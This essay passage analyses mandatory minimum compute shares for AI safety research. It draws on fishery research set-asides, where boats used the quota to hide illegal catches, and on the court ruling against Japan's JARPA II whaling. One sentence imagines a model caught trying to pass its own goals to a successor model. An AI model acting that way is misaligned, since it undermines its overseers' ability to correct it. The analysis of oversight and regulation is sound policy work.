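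A threshold above 100 percent means that taking compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much compute customers can use. The starting share matters because a company with most of its compute in capability research loses little time by giving up one percentage point. If safety learning mostly happens without dedicated compute, extra chips add little compared with extra time, which favours slowing capability research. If safety research is very unproductive, the opposite holds, because delay mainly prolongs exposure to risky models. At a tenth of the assumed productivity, taking a point from customers removes more danger than taking one from capability research.

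Customers who have already lost much of their compute value the rest more highly, so large safety programmes should draw compute from capability research. In the main case, the switch to capability research comes once customers have given up about 30 percent of their services over the period, even if they can use all the freed compute afterwards. A 25 percent safety floor taken entirely from customers' compute would reduce their services by about 25 percent, just below that threshold.

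Company accounts suggest that compute for safety research should often come from capability research, which is the cheaper source in every case when it starts with more than about 64 percent of compute. Gan calculates from Anthropic's registration statement that at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. This figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64 percent. OpenAI spent about three quarters of its 2024 compute budget on research and development, but only about half in 2025. The best source may therefore differ between companies and from year to year.

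Even when the compute for safety should come from capability research, capability research's share need not fall to 5 percent. Under the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, Gan's equations have the company finishing in month 33, about 15 months late. That exceeds the 12-month limit on delay that Gan includes in case a rival overtakes the company. If safety research also advanced capability as much as giving capability research another 5 percent of compute would, as the AI Futures Project assumes, the company would finish about 10 months late, within the limit. The group values delay because it leaves more time for safety work before AI becomes very dangerous. Gan's regulator has the same aim but also counts what delay costs customers, and accepts delay only when it is the cheapest way to reduce danger.

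In this model, the burden of a safety floor falls on customers, who go without some services. The model has no prices, so it can't be used to predict whether a floor would reduce profits or raise subscription fees. It also doesn't include funding from outside the company. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on the processors used for AI should fund safety research. Buyers of the hardware would be the first to pay that tax.

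### The fall from 75 to 51 percent

Under Gan's varying rule, the company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and reduces the share in stages to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent but leaves customers worse off. Early safety work takes less from customers because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to withhold from them, and the knowledge gained protects against nearly all the danger still to come.

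The assumed 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example". When Gan starts from lower figures, the same approach reduces the chance from 25 percent to 14 percent, or from 5 percent to 2.6 percent. Someone who thinks the danger is small can accept the equations and still conclude that the safety floor removes only two or three percentage points of risk.

Gan also assumed how effective the research would be, setting its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the danger from 75 to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project had given 40 percent as the possible result of a system of limits on risk, not of a pause. Under Gan's assumption, the varying share reduced the danger to 51 percent. If the pause had reduced the danger to 30 percent, the varying share would have reduced it to 43 percent. If the pause had reduced it to 50 percent,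 the varying share would have reduced it to 58 percent. The calculation uses no measurement of what safety research has achieved, so it cannot be evidence that a larger share works.

The answer to who should pay depends less on the assumptions. The threshold is the same for starting risks from 5 to 90 percent, because changing the starting risk scales the danger from both sources equally. It also stays between 62 and 65 percent when Gan changes the assumed result of the pause or the timing of the danger.

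### Committing to a share under uncertainty

A legislature that writes a percentage into law has to choose it before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan models this uncertainty with 13 possible versions of the research. In some it is weak, in others its results stop protecting against stronger models, and three include capability spillover. A split's shortfall in each version is how much worse it does than what the regulator would have chosen knowing that version was true. Among the constant splits that stay within the limits on lost services and delay in all 13 versions, the regulator picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

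If customers can use all the freed compute, the winning split gives capability research 50 percent, safety 14.5 percent and customers the rest. In the ten versions without capability spillover, the regulator loses almost nothing by choosing a split before knowing how well the safety research works, because that affects neither the services customers lose nor the finishing date. The same splits are therefore feasible in all ten versions. Among those splits, more safety research is nearly always better, whether it works well or badly.

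This no longer holds when there is spillover, meaning that safety research also advances capability. Gan assumes that a unit of safety compute then advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research. Extra safety research therefore speeds up progress, and better models reach customers earlier. A regulator who had committed to 14.5 percent could have required a larger safety share without exceeding the limit on lost services.

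That missed chance accounts for most of the 6-point loss. Spillover itself does little harm in the model, raising the risk of catastrophe from 58.0 to 58.7 percent at a fixed 14.5 percent share. A regulator who knew about the spillover would have chosen a larger share and reduced the risk to about 53 percent. In Gan's main case, capability spillover is therefore a reason to fund more safety research, although it is usually treated as a reason for caution about funding it.

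The conclusion depends on the spillover being modest and on the company obeying the rule and labeling its work honestly. It also comes from comparing only constant splits, so it leaves out the gain from changing the share over time. Still, it gives regulators a reason to find out first whether safety work advances capability. Knowing that would remove the worst loss in the main case, which learning whether the research is weak would not reduce. The danger can be large even when committing early loses little. In Gan's bleakest version, where danger continues after the period ends, the chosen split leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99 percent.

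### A constant share or a limit on risk

The AI Futures Project calls its own proposed minimum shares an imperfect proxy for lower risk. It would eventually prefer a direct limit on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Several outside assessors, each with the same access to the company as an employee, would estimate the risk of its planned work, and a weighted average of their estimates would determine whether the work could go ahead. A 1 percent limit would still be far from safe, because three companies that each ran that risk for 18 months would together create about a 42 percent chance of existential catastrophe.

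In Gan's equations, most of the delay from a constant share can come early rather than late, which is the group's main complaint about it. Suppose the company cuts capability research from 50 to 5 percent of its compute and keeps it there. At the start, it advances at 32 percent of its full-speed pace. By the end, it advances at 76 percent of the full-speed pace for the same level of capability, because it reaches that level later, when it has far more compute.

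This complaint applies when the safety share is taken from capability research. If the compute comes from customers instead, a safety floor doesn't delay any capability. The complaint therefore counts mainly against caps on capability research and against floors as high as the AI Futures Project's two, which leave almost nothing for capability research. It mostly doesn't apply to a modest safety floor without such a cap.

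It is also uncertain whether late time is worth more. Gan finds that early cuts to capability research do more good, since they delay every later stage and give knowledge longer to build up. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI speeds up safety research. In Gan's main case, stronger models speed up capability research tenfold but don't speed up safety research. That seems hard to defend for a period that begins with AI automating software engineering. If safety research also became more than about three times as productive over the period, the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute could rise over time. The AI Futures Project clearly expects AI to help with safety but doesn't estimate how much.

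Another objection is that a share measures effort, not results. A company could use a quarter of its compute for safety and learn nothing that makes its models less dangerous, and an auditor who checked only the split would not notice. In the main case of Gan's 13 versions, giving safety 14.5 percent of compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. If safety research is a quarter as productive, the same share lowers it from 97.9 to 96.8 percent.

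A limit on risk would encourage some precautions that a minimum share does not. Suppose a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor. The sensible response is to withdraw the model until engineers understand the fault. A compute rule could only make the company do less capability research, but a limit on risk would give it a reason to withdraw the model. The company would also have a reason to choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or to give a named person the authority to shut systems down.

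Risk limits depend on accurate assessments, and nobody has a tested way of estimating the chance of an AI takeover to within a percentage point. Companies will press assessors for low estimates. A government could also pressure them to punish a company it disliked, and the company would struggle to prove that the assessors were biased. A compute split is harder to abuse in this way because the same percentage applies to everyone. The AI Futures Project acknowledges all this and warns that a badly run system of risk limits could displace rules that are harder to game.

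Splitting compute also requires judgment, because somebody has to decide which work counts as safety and which as capability. Westover and Sheffield note that a regulator could avoid this problem by counting everything an AI company does as capability work. They reject that option partly because a company under a cap would then have no compute left to improve safety. They would instead count only doubtful cases as capability work, because they consider it less serious to restrict harmless work by mistake than to let capability research through. The same rule would suit a minimum safety share, because it would stop a company from filling its quota with doubtful projects.

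Regulators could also adjust the required share as they learn more. The AI Futures Project would have the government test frontier models regularly, including unreleased ones, and change the percentages if capabilities advanced too fast. This would help control the pace, but capability tests don't measure the quality of safety research. To slow progress at later stages, the group suggests letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. In its modelling, this rule slows progress less than compute floors do while AI is weak, but more once AI is strong. A regulator could combine the rule with a minimum share for safety research.

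A minimum share for safety research may be worth keeping even with a good limit on risk. Monthly limits encourage companies to make their current operations safe, but the AI Futures Project doubts that such limits would do enough to encourage research that takes years to produce results. A company could stay under the 1 percent limit by monitoring its current models closely while neglecting the harder problem of controlling much stronger ones.

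## Fish quota sold to pay for research

In 1999, fisheries regulators in the north-eastern United States began reserving part of the catch to pay for research. Their programmes have a track record, which the minimum shares for safety research proposed for AI companies do not yet have. One programme ended after fishermen used it to hide illegal catches, while another still raises about $5 million a year.

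### From reserved fish to research money

NOAA Fisheries' *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the steps of a set-aside, which involve that federal agency and the regional councils that write fishing rules for each stretch of coast:

1. A council reserves some fish or fishing days and lists the research it wants.
2. Scientists apply. At least three specialists score each proposal, and a panel that includes people from the fishing industry judges how useful the results would be.
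3. NOAA Fisheries awards the winners a number of pounds or days instead of money.
4. Each winner finds boats to catch the fish. The scientist and the boat owner split the proceeds, or the owner buys the right to fish outright.
5. The scientist pays for the study with this money. The government contributes none.

A boat owner won't pay to catch fish that an ordinary permit already allows. Brandon Muffley, who works for the Mid-Atlantic council, explained this to the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (2023), through which the coastal states coordinate their fishing rules. Reserved quota therefore comes with exemptions, which are what owners are really paying for. For example, a boat that uses reserved quota may fish in a closed season or land more than the usual limit for one trip.

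Fish quota reserved for research has value to boat owners only while the ordinary limits restrict their fishing. New England's herring set-aside let boats keep fishing in an area after regulators had closed it to everyone else, so in years when the areas stayed open, owners had little reason to pay for it. The New England Fishery Management Council's *Program Review of New England Research Set-Aside Programs* (2019) shows that boats landed 39 percent of the reserved herring in 2014, 32 percent in 2016 and none in 2017. The council had reserved 2,196 tonnes for 2017, and research received no money from it.

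The research budget is uncertain even when the catch is valuable, because NOAA Fisheries may have to estimate the price one to three years before the boats sell the fish. Scallops sold for more than the estimate every year from 2013 to 2016, which added between $157,000 and $606,000 a year to research. In 2017 they sold for $9.86 a pound instead of the expected $12, and research lost about $816,000.

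Regulators subtract the set-aside before they divide the catch among the states, so a 3 percent set-aside cuts everyone's quota by 3 percent, even for boats that never take part.

Safety researchers can use reserved chips without selling them first. The parallel to a grant of fish would be closer if a company donated compute to an outside nonprofit, as the AI Futures Project would allow, and the nonprofit rented out the chips to pay its staff.

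### The Mid-Atlantic auction

The Mid-Atlantic council, whose waters run from New York to North Carolina, funded its first projects in 2002. Each year it could reserve up to 3 percent of a species' allowed landings. By 2014 the programme had paid over $16 million for 41 projects, according to the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *Research Set-Aside Program*. That is about $1.2 million a year. Others involved have counted 39 or 44 projects.

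The best-known project was a trawl survey of fish stocks, and managers have used its data. Muffley told the commission that the survey eventually took almost all the money, so other scientists wondered why they should apply.

The council had hoped that fishermen and scientists would work together, so that fishermen would trust the science behind their catch limits. A scientist could make a private deal with a boat owner who also helped with the study. The scientist could instead hand the quota to the National Fisheries Institute, a seafood trade association, which auctioned it in lots of, say, 1,000 pounds of summer flounder. Bidders had to pay to join the institute but didn't have to take part in the research. Neither the council nor NOAA Fisheries had authority over the auction.

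Economists who advised the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council saw advantages in decoupling the harvest from the research. In the council's *Decoupling Allowances and Forage and Ecosystem Species*, they argue that an auction will probably raise more money than a scientist who has to find a partner and bargain, because competing bidders push the price up. An auction also directs the quota to the boats that can profit most from it, and a boat that can't use its quota late in the season can pass it on. Decoupling also makes it easier to fund work that catches few saleable fish, such as tagging studies.

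Nobody outside the industry knows how much more the auction raised. The industry treated individual bids as proprietary and gave the economists only summary statistics, according to the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *Potential Redevelopment of the Research Set Aside Program* (2022). The economists had to simulate auctions instead, with 150 bidders, 40 lots of 10,000 pounds of summer flounder and a minimum price of $1.50 a pound. In one version, each boat paid $100 to enter and administration took 4 percent of sales. In another, the entry fee was $500 and administration took 12.5 percent. Selling every lot at the minimum price would raise $600,000, of which administration would take $24,000 in the first version and $75,000 in the second. The economists also tried versions in which bidders colluded, or in which commercial and recreational boats bid separately. They concluded that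 how well an auction did compared with private deals depended critically on its design.

The economists wanted future bids made public, as bids for federal timber and offshore wind leases are. Similarly, if an AI company rented out chips on behalf of its safety researchers and kept the prices secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether the researchers had received what the chips were worth.

Decoupling also weakened oversight. A crew that takes part in a study has a reason to count its catch accurately, because its own project depends on the quota. An auction buyer owes the scientist nothing more after paying. *Research Set-Aside (RSA) Workshop Meeting 3* (Muffley, Seeley and Loftus, 2021), a summary of a meeting on enforcement, records that scientists were not responsible for violations by the boats. By NOAA's count, 103 boats made more than 2,000 trips under the programme in 2014. Boats could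 also trade quota with each other during the season, so an officer on the dock often could not tell how much a boat had left.

Some buyers ran party and charter boats, which take paying anglers to sea. Commercial boats sell their catch to dealers, who file their own reports, but anglers take their fish home, so the captain's report was the only record of their catch. Massachusetts stopped issuing permits to these boats after 2011, partly because few captains called in before landing, as the state required.

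Party boats' use of research quota also made other research less precise. Government samplers estimate the recreational catch by riding on boats and interviewing anglers, and they had to skip trips that used the quota because the exemptions would have distorted the results. This left them with fewer trips to sample.

### How boats hid their catch

The fraud relied on the exemptions, and fishermen called the permit a "license to steal". For example, a hypothetical boat with an ordinary limit of 200 pounds a trip and 10,000 pounds of research quota comes in with 2,000 pounds of summer flounder. If an officer is waiting, the captain declares 1,800 pounds as research fish and has 8,200 pounds of quota left. If nobody is there, the captain reports only the ordinary 200 pounds, sells all 2,000, and still has 10,000 pounds of quota to show an officer next time. One purchase of quota could therefore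 cover any number of illegal trips.

The reporting system made this easier. Captains had to phone in before and after each trip, but some left a trip open for days after landing. Todd Smith, a NOAA special agent, gave the workshop the example of a trip that ended on 14 December 2011. The captain closed it at 9:45 in the morning on 17 December, reporting zero pounds of research fish, and opened the next trip one minute later. Such a delay gave captains time to see whether anyone had noticed the landing and to agree on a story with the dealer.

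New York officials and NOAA compared their harvest data every week, but nobody checked the captains' logs against the dealers' reports. That check might have failed anyway, because some dealers took part and allegedly changed their reports to match the false logs. Maureen Davidson of New York's environment department told the workshop that law enforcement, not administrative checks, had uncovered the illegal activity.

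Smith said investigators had documented four boats landing almost 600,000 pounds above New York's limits without counting the fish against research quota. The main court cases cover 2009 to 2011, when New York's commercial boats, 61 to 80 of them a year, reported a total of about 766,000 pounds of summer flounder under the programme. If the four boats' hidden catch dates from the same years, it was equal to roughly three quarters of the reported total. At about $2 a pound, the price in one of the cases, it was worth $1.2 million, as much as the programme raised for research in an average year.

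The penalties varied a lot:

- Anthony Joseph, a Long Island fisherman, hid about 302,000 pounds worth $626,000 over 158 trips. He received seven months in prison and had to pay $603,000, according to the Justice Department's *Long Island Fisherman Sentenced to Prison Time and Pay More Than $600,000* (2015).
- Alan Dresner, a Brooklyn dealer, falsified at least 120 reports to hide 246,376 pounds, largely the same fish as Joseph's. Courthouse News reported a sentence of four months in prison, a $6,000 fine and a $15,000 payment to a marine programme.
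- Charles Wertz, another Long Island fisherman, and his dealer company hid more than 86,000 pounds worth nearly $200,000. They agreed to pay between $480,000 and $516,000, according to Sport Fishing's *Fisherman Found Guilty of Falsifying Catch Records*.
- A dealer named Parente and his business agreed to pay $932,000 in fines and restitution and another $110,000 to improve seagrass and flounder habitat. Courthouse News reported that the plea deal also barred Parente from holding a federal dealer's licence.

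Lee Anderson, one of the council's economists, gave the workshop a simple condition for when cheating pays:

> chance of punishment × penalty < price of fish × extra fish landed

Joseph's payment was slightly less than the value of the fish, so without the prison term cheating would have been profitable even if punishment had been certain. Wertz and his company agreed to pay about two and a half times the value of the fish, enough to deter someone who expected at least a 40 percent chance of punishment. That is a high chance, because officers have to catch the captain, prosecutors have to bring charges and a court has to convict. If each step has a 50 percent chance of happening, the chance of punishment is one in eight, and the penalty has to exceed eight times the gain to deter cheating.

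Prison and the loss of a livelihood add to the deterrent. Jim Gilmore of New York told the commission that the worst offender lost every permit, had to close his business and served four months in federal prison. But workshop participants said that judges often found quota cases too complicated to be worth pursuing.

State law was another weak point. New Jersey had no law on set-asides, so it gave boats a permit meant for collecting animals "for strictly scientific purposes only", although the boats did no science. The state could suspend a permit but could not enforce conditions it had added. When about 27 boats applied in 2010, the state found that 25 operators connected with the applications had earlier fishing violations.

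The council had asked for tighter rules in 2012. NOAA Fisheries agreed to require boats, starting in 2014, to call at least an hour before landing, and to build a system that would alert officers to research trips. It refused to make dealers report how much research fish they bought, because the rule would have missed party boats and dealers without federal permits. In 2014 the council suspended the programme by setting the reserved amount to zero.

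The council also doubted that the science was worth the cost, and says several completed projects failed review. Its economists dispute part of this. They found that NOAA had accepted the final reports of all but two of 44 projects, and they thought critics had confused poor research with sound research that managers didn't need.

The cheating continued after the set-aside was suspended. Christopher Winkler, captain of a Long Island trawler, took too much summer flounder and black sea bass on at least 200 trips between 2014 and 2017, most of them after the suspension, and falsified the logs. His 30-month prison term, reported in the Justice Department's *Long Island Fisherman Sentenced for Role in Fisheries Fraud Conspiracy*, was longer than Joseph's or Dresner's. The basic temptation to cheat came from low trip limits and unwatched docks, though research quota had given captains a good excuse.

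The scientists were funded by selling the quota, so they could be paid in full even when buyers abused it. The abuse mainly harmed the fish stock, the catch records that scientists use to assess the stock, and honest crews. It probably also reduced research income, because a captain whose quota never ran out had little need to buy more.

A cap on capability research that exempts safety work would create a similar temptation. A company near Dean and Larsen's 15 percent cap could run capability experiments on chips it had listed under safety, and show inspectors a real safety project when they asked. A safety floor without a cap is less open to this kind of abuse, because the safety label wouldn't exempt the company from anything. (The company could still use the label to meet its quota.)

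A few AI companies should be easier to watch than 103 boats, and their computers can log every job automatically. But an inspector who finds a training run on reserved chips still has to judge whether it is safety research, whereas a fisheries officer who reaches the dock in time only has to weigh the flounder.

### Why the scallop programme survived

New England's scallop set-aside is the oldest and largest of these programmes. From 2000 to 2018 it funded about $34 million of research, against $4 million for monkfish and less than $1 million for herring. It pays for surveys of the scallop beds, which help regulators decide which areas to open, and for work on fishing gear that catches fewer sea turtles and unwanted fish.

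Most of the money from the reserved scallops goes to fishermen. Saving Seafood (2021) reported that the 2021–22 set-aside would bring in about $12.5 million, with $3 million for research and $9.5 million for the fishermen. NOAA Fisheries' more recent estimates show a similar split.

| Reserved catch | Yearly value | For research | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scallops, 2021–22 | $12.5 million | $3 million | 24% |
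| Scallops, more recent estimate | $20 million | $5 million | 25% |
| Monkfish, more recent estimate | $1.75 million | $300,000 | 17% |

The other 76 percent of the 2021–22 money covers the costs of catching scallops, such as fuel, crew and the use of the boat, and leaves the owner some profit. Research can get only what remains after the owner has received enough to make the trip worthwhile, so its share is low even in a rich fishery.

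Without the set-aside, ordinary boats would have caught much the same scallops and paid for much the same fuel and crew, so the three quarters of the money that doesn't reach research isn't wasted. If costs are similar either way, the fleet gives up closer to $3 million than $12.5 million. The larger figure therefore overstates both what research gains and what the industry gives up.

A fishery's percentage is also a poor guide to what researchers would get from a similar percentage of compute. In 2017 the scallop set-aside was 2.7 percent of the annual catch limit, but a quarter of the proceeds went to research, so scientists received the equivalent of about 0.7 percent of the catch. An AI company that reserved 2.7 percent of its compute could let researchers use all of it.

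In 2011, the scallop council replaced its percentage reserve, which had started at 1 percent and later rose to 2 percent, with a fixed 1.25 million pounds of scallops a year (now 1.275 million). A fixed amount works tolerably well for scallops because a fishery can't triple its catch every year, whereas OpenAI roughly tripled its compute each year. If the stock declines, the same number of pounds becomes a larger share.

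NOAA Fisheries says that boats in the scallop programme typically catch the reserved scallops on separate trips from the research. It defends the separation because surveys and tagging studies seldom catch enough to sell. The Mid-Atlantic economists, however, attribute the programme's success to keeping harvest and research together.

The scientist's remaining link to the fishing is responsibility for the boats. The scientist usually chooses them, signs their permits and must have safeguards to keep their catch within the award. NOAA Fisheries checks the record of every boat and captain and allows at most 50 boats per project. If the safeguards fail, the scientist may find it harder to win future funding, and so is likely to choose partners more carefully than an auctioneer would.

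Scallop fishing is also easier to police. Boats catch scallops mostly in federal waters and mainly with one type of gear, and they make far fewer research trips than the Mid-Atlantic boats did. Dan McKiernan of the Massachusetts fisheries agency told the commission that the New England set-asides require no enforcement work from the state. The programs differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much of the Mid-Atlantic's trouble came from the auction. But it does show that boats can catch reserved fish separately from the research without widespread fraud, at least when there are few boats and someone is responsible for each boat.

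The 2019 New England review called the programmes "highly successful", especially the one for scallops, and advised the council to be careful about changing them. The panel spoke to 20 people in confidence and surveyed many more online. But its members came from the councils and the parts of NOAA that run the programmes, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

However, the panel found that the programmes had no explicit test for ruling out projects, so almost any fishery study could qualify for a set-aside. OpenAI's pledge had a similar gap, since nobody had settled which safety work counted towards it. The panel also heard complaints that financial oversight was unclear. It knew of no irregularities but recommended an internal audit. Few scientists applied, in part because many were unable or unwilling to go into business with a fishing boat. The panel couldn't say whether the herring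 and monkfish programmes had a future.

### The attempt to revive the Mid-Atlantic programme

The Mid-Atlantic council began to reconsider its own set-aside around 2019, because it still had more research to do than it could pay for. One of the hardest questions was whether money from one species could pay for research on another. Summer flounder and black sea bass had earned almost all the income. Under the old rules, at most 25 percent of the revenue from one species could fund research on others, although surveys that covered many species were exempt. If summer flounder quota raised $1 million, at least $750,000 had to go to summer flounder research or a broad survey.

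Some wanted a stricter rule that would keep all of a species' revenue for research on that species. The economists saw the appeal, since no fishery would subsidise another. But revenue from a cheap species could never cover the research on it, however badly managers needed that research. Many cheap species are forage fish, which larger fish eat, so ignorance about them can affect the valuable fisheries too. Regulators also tend to set cautious catch limits when they know little about a species, and those limits restrict fishing communities that are often small and have little political influence.

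To get around this, the economists suggested that the council sell cheap and valuable quota in a single lot, rotate the set-aside among the valuable fisheries, or pool the money for research on the whole ecosystem. They also wanted a third party to run any new auction under clear rules from the council.

AI companies could run into the same problem if they tied each product's safety budget to its sales. Today's chatbots would get plenty of research, but future systems would get none because they have no sales yet. Reserving a share of the company's total compute avoids this, as long as researchers can use it to study future systems.

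By 2022 the council's research committee had drafted a new programme. Muffley (2022), in *Research Set-Aside Program Redevelopment*, lists its main changes. Boats would no longer be allowed to mix research fish and ordinary fish of the same species on one trip, which would remove the captain's easiest excuse. They would have to call before landing and could transfer quota only in limited cases, such as damage to a boat. States could restrict which boats took part. The council would also treat the percentage as a ceiling and reserve less in years when it needed less research. The committee recommended going ahead, with conditions, and the council agreed in June 2022 to continue the work.

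The states would have to do most of the policing on shore, and many didn't want to. McKiernan said Massachusetts had 84 enforcement officers, down from about 140, and only half of the 84 were on the coast. He also doubted that the auction would raise as much as before. Commercial boats were leaving some of their ordinary summer flounder quota unused, so they had less reason to buy more. He expected party boats to be the main buyers, and their catches are the hardest to check. Jason McNamee of Rhode Island was more hopeful, because electronic reports and tracking devices could do much of the work that had overwhelmed the states before.

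In July 2023 the commission voted 13 to 3, with NOAA abstaining, to recommend that any new set-aside leave out the species that the states manage jointly with the council. That would exclude summer flounder, black sea bass, scup, bluefish and dogfish. The recommendation isn't binding, but the council can't run the programme without the states' help. If the council follows it, it will have to fund research from species that have never raised much money.

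The programme is suspended but remains in the regulations. NOAA Fisheries announced new scallop awards for 2026 but lists no active grants in the Mid-Atlantic.

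## Commercial work labelled as research

The Mid-Atlantic boats never claimed that selling flounder was research. In other schemes, a government lifts a ban or lowers a tax for anyone whose activity counts as research. People can then earn the benefit by doing more research or by applying the label to something they already do. Applying the label is usually easier, especially where the definition of research is vague and the person who benefits also fills in the form that classifies the activity.

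An AI company required to reserve a minimum share of its budget or compute for safety research would be the first to classify its own projects. Outsiders have detected relabelling in two older cases. An international court examined Japan's whaling programme in detail, and economists studied the tax returns of Chinese manufacturers. Both the whalers and the manufacturers did some real research, so their critics had to show that it could not account for everything they had labelled as research.

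### Japan's whaling permits

The 1946 whaling convention lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government decides how many, and the convention's catch limits don't apply to whales killed under the permit. Permit holders must process the carcasses as far as is practical and deal with the proceeds as their government directs, so they can sell the meat.

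This exemption became much more valuable after 1982, when the International Whaling Commission, which sets limits under the convention, voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. The moratorium took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season. The next season, Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic that killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. In 2005 it immediately followed this with a second programme, JARPA II, with yearly targets of 850 minke whales (about double the previous target), 50 fin whales and 50 humpback whales. Japan said it needed the extra whales to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem and to model how whale species compete for food.

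Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010, arguing that Japan's whaling research was a guise for commercial whaling. The court's judgment, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), records Australia's evidence, including a Japanese official's statement in 1983 that the government wanted "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan said Australia had taken such statements out of context. Supporters of the moratorium on commercial whaling had justified it by a lack of data on whale stocks, and Japan said it had therefore thought it best to start collecting data as soon as possible.

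### The Court's test

Australia proposed four criteria for scientific research: defined and achievable questions, appropriate methods, peer review and no harm to whale stocks. The Court declined to adopt them as a definition, because they largely described what one expert considered well-conceived research, and it offered no definition of its own. It accepted that JARPA II broadly involved scientific research because the programme's scientists collected and analysed data systematically.

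The Court then asked whether the killing was for the purposes of that research. It judged this by whether the programme's use of lethal methods, in both design and implementation, was reasonable given its stated aims. The test does not require proof of what officials secretly wanted. The Court accepted that governments often pursue several goals and that Japan could sell whale meat to fund research. But the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed, so Japan could not kill extra ones to raise money.

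An auditor could similarly ask an AI company how much compute a project's safety question would justify by itself. A rule requiring pure motives would exclude nearly all safety work, because most of it also brings the company some commercial benefit.

#### How Japan arrived at 850 whales

Researchers who want to detect a trend need more animals if the trend is slight or the study is short. One of Japan's calculations concerned the proportion of mature female minkes that were pregnant. These are the numbers of whales it would have to kill each year, assuming that 90 percent were pregnant at the start:

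| Rate of decline to detect | Six-year study | Twelve-year study |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |
| 3% | 138 | 18 |

Doubling the length of the study cuts the yearly catch by almost seven eighths, and looking for a 2 percent decline instead of 1 percent cuts it by more than three quarters. Japan's scientists chose the six-year period and a decline of between 1 and 1.5 percent, which gave a yearly catch of 663 to 1,617 whales. They made similar choices for five other measurements, such as the thickness of blubber, which consistently gave a catch of about 850.

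Nobody disputed the formula. The Court objected that, for five of the six measurements, Japan had given little reason for choosing values that required so many whales. Australia argued that Japan had started with the number of whales it wanted and worked backwards, and the Court thought the missing explanations supported this argument.

The targets for larger whales made the minke target harder to defend. One of Japan's main reasons for doubling the minke catch was to study competition between minkes and larger whales. But it planned to kill only 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year, when by its own calculation it needed at least 131 of each to detect a particular change in the age at which they mature. It also used a twelve-year period for these species, so at the review planned after six years, it would have had usable data on minkes but not on their competitors.

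Japan's own expert witness, Lars Walløe, thought a sample size of 850 was about right. He also called the six-year period "arbitrary" and said that funding seemed to have influenced the sample sizes, though he saw nothing wrong with that.

An AI safety experiment leaves similar room for choice. Suppose a team tests whether a training method makes models more honest. It could train one small model three times, or models of five sizes three times each, with the larger models taking most of the compute. Both designs are real experiments, but a company with a quota to fill has a reason to choose the larger one. An auditor could reasonably ask what the company would learn from the additional runs.

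#### Alternatives to killing whales

Australia and Japan agreed that researchers could not examine organs and stomach contents without killing the whale. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling*, Australia recommended collecting much of the other information with satellite tags, small tissue samples, photographs and acoustic tracking. The Court expected Japan to have considered whether these methods could replace part of the catch, but did not require Japan to use them wherever they were available.

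When a judge asked for that analysis, Japan cited two documents. One was a one-page 1997 summary of a disagreement among the commission's scientists. The other was an unpublished paper about the earlier programme, dated 2007, two years after JARPA II began. The paper described lethal methods as more desirable, partly because they "could recover the cost for research".

#### What the whalers caught and the scientists published

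JARPA II's whalers killed 853 minke whales in the first season, close to the target, but fell short in every later season. They killed 505 and 551 in the next two seasons, 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13. Over the first seven seasons they killed 18 fin whales, and they never killed a humpback.

Japan blamed the shortfall in minke whales on a fire on its main ship and sabotage by the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society, an anti-whaling group. The Court found it plausible that sabotage had reduced some catches, but catches had already dropped before the incidents Japan described. The main ship could not haul larger fin whales aboard, and Japan had spared the humpbacks at the request of the commission's chair. Australia thought the minke catch followed demand for whale meat.

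Whatever the cause, Japan left its aims and targets unchanged. It told the Court that a smaller catch could still produce useful results if Japan extended the research or accepted less accuracy. This weakened its argument that the research had needed 850 minke whales a year.

By the time of the judgment, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minkes. Japan cited two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine of those whales and did not address the programme's aims. It had also submitted eight papers to the commission's scientists, but six were reports on the voyages. Japan argued that nobody could fairly assess the output before the programme's first review, due in 2014, and that the commission's scientists had recognised the value of its genetic and age data. The Court agreed that most results would come after the planned research periods. But the first six-year phase had ended in 2011, and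 the Court judged the output limited.

Japan told the Court that commercial whalers hunt valuable species, whereas researchers also take species worth little. But almost all the whales killed in JARPA II were minkes. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary subcommittee that people prized minke meat for its flavour, and that the programme was "necessary to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat".

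### The ruling and what Japan did next

The Court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them. Judges Owada, Abraham, Bennouna and Yusuf dissented. The majority did not decide whether JARPA II was commercial whaling in disguise, as Australia alleged, because under the convention any whaling that was neither for research nor for aboriginal subsistence broke the moratorium. The ruling therefore establishes only that Japan hadn't justified the scale of the killing.

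Japan initially argued that a court can't properly judge scientific policy, and should intervene only if a government's decision was arbitrary, plainly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, it accepted a test of objective reasonableness. Its earlier position still has some force, because much of the judgment rests on explanations that Japan failed to provide, and the Court conceded that poor transparency doesn't prove that a choice lacked scientific grounds. Under such a test, an honest research team could fail because it keeps bad records, while a better-organised team could pass by writing convincing reasons for an inflated budget.

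Following the reporting rules did not settle whether Japan's programme was research. The Court found by 13 votes to 3 that Japan had met the commission's procedural rules, since it had submitted its plan for review on time and with the required information. Sixty-three of the scientists involved had refused to take part in that review because they hadn't finished assessing the first programme. An AI company could likewise file every required disclosure even if much of the work it reports as safety research has little to do with safety.

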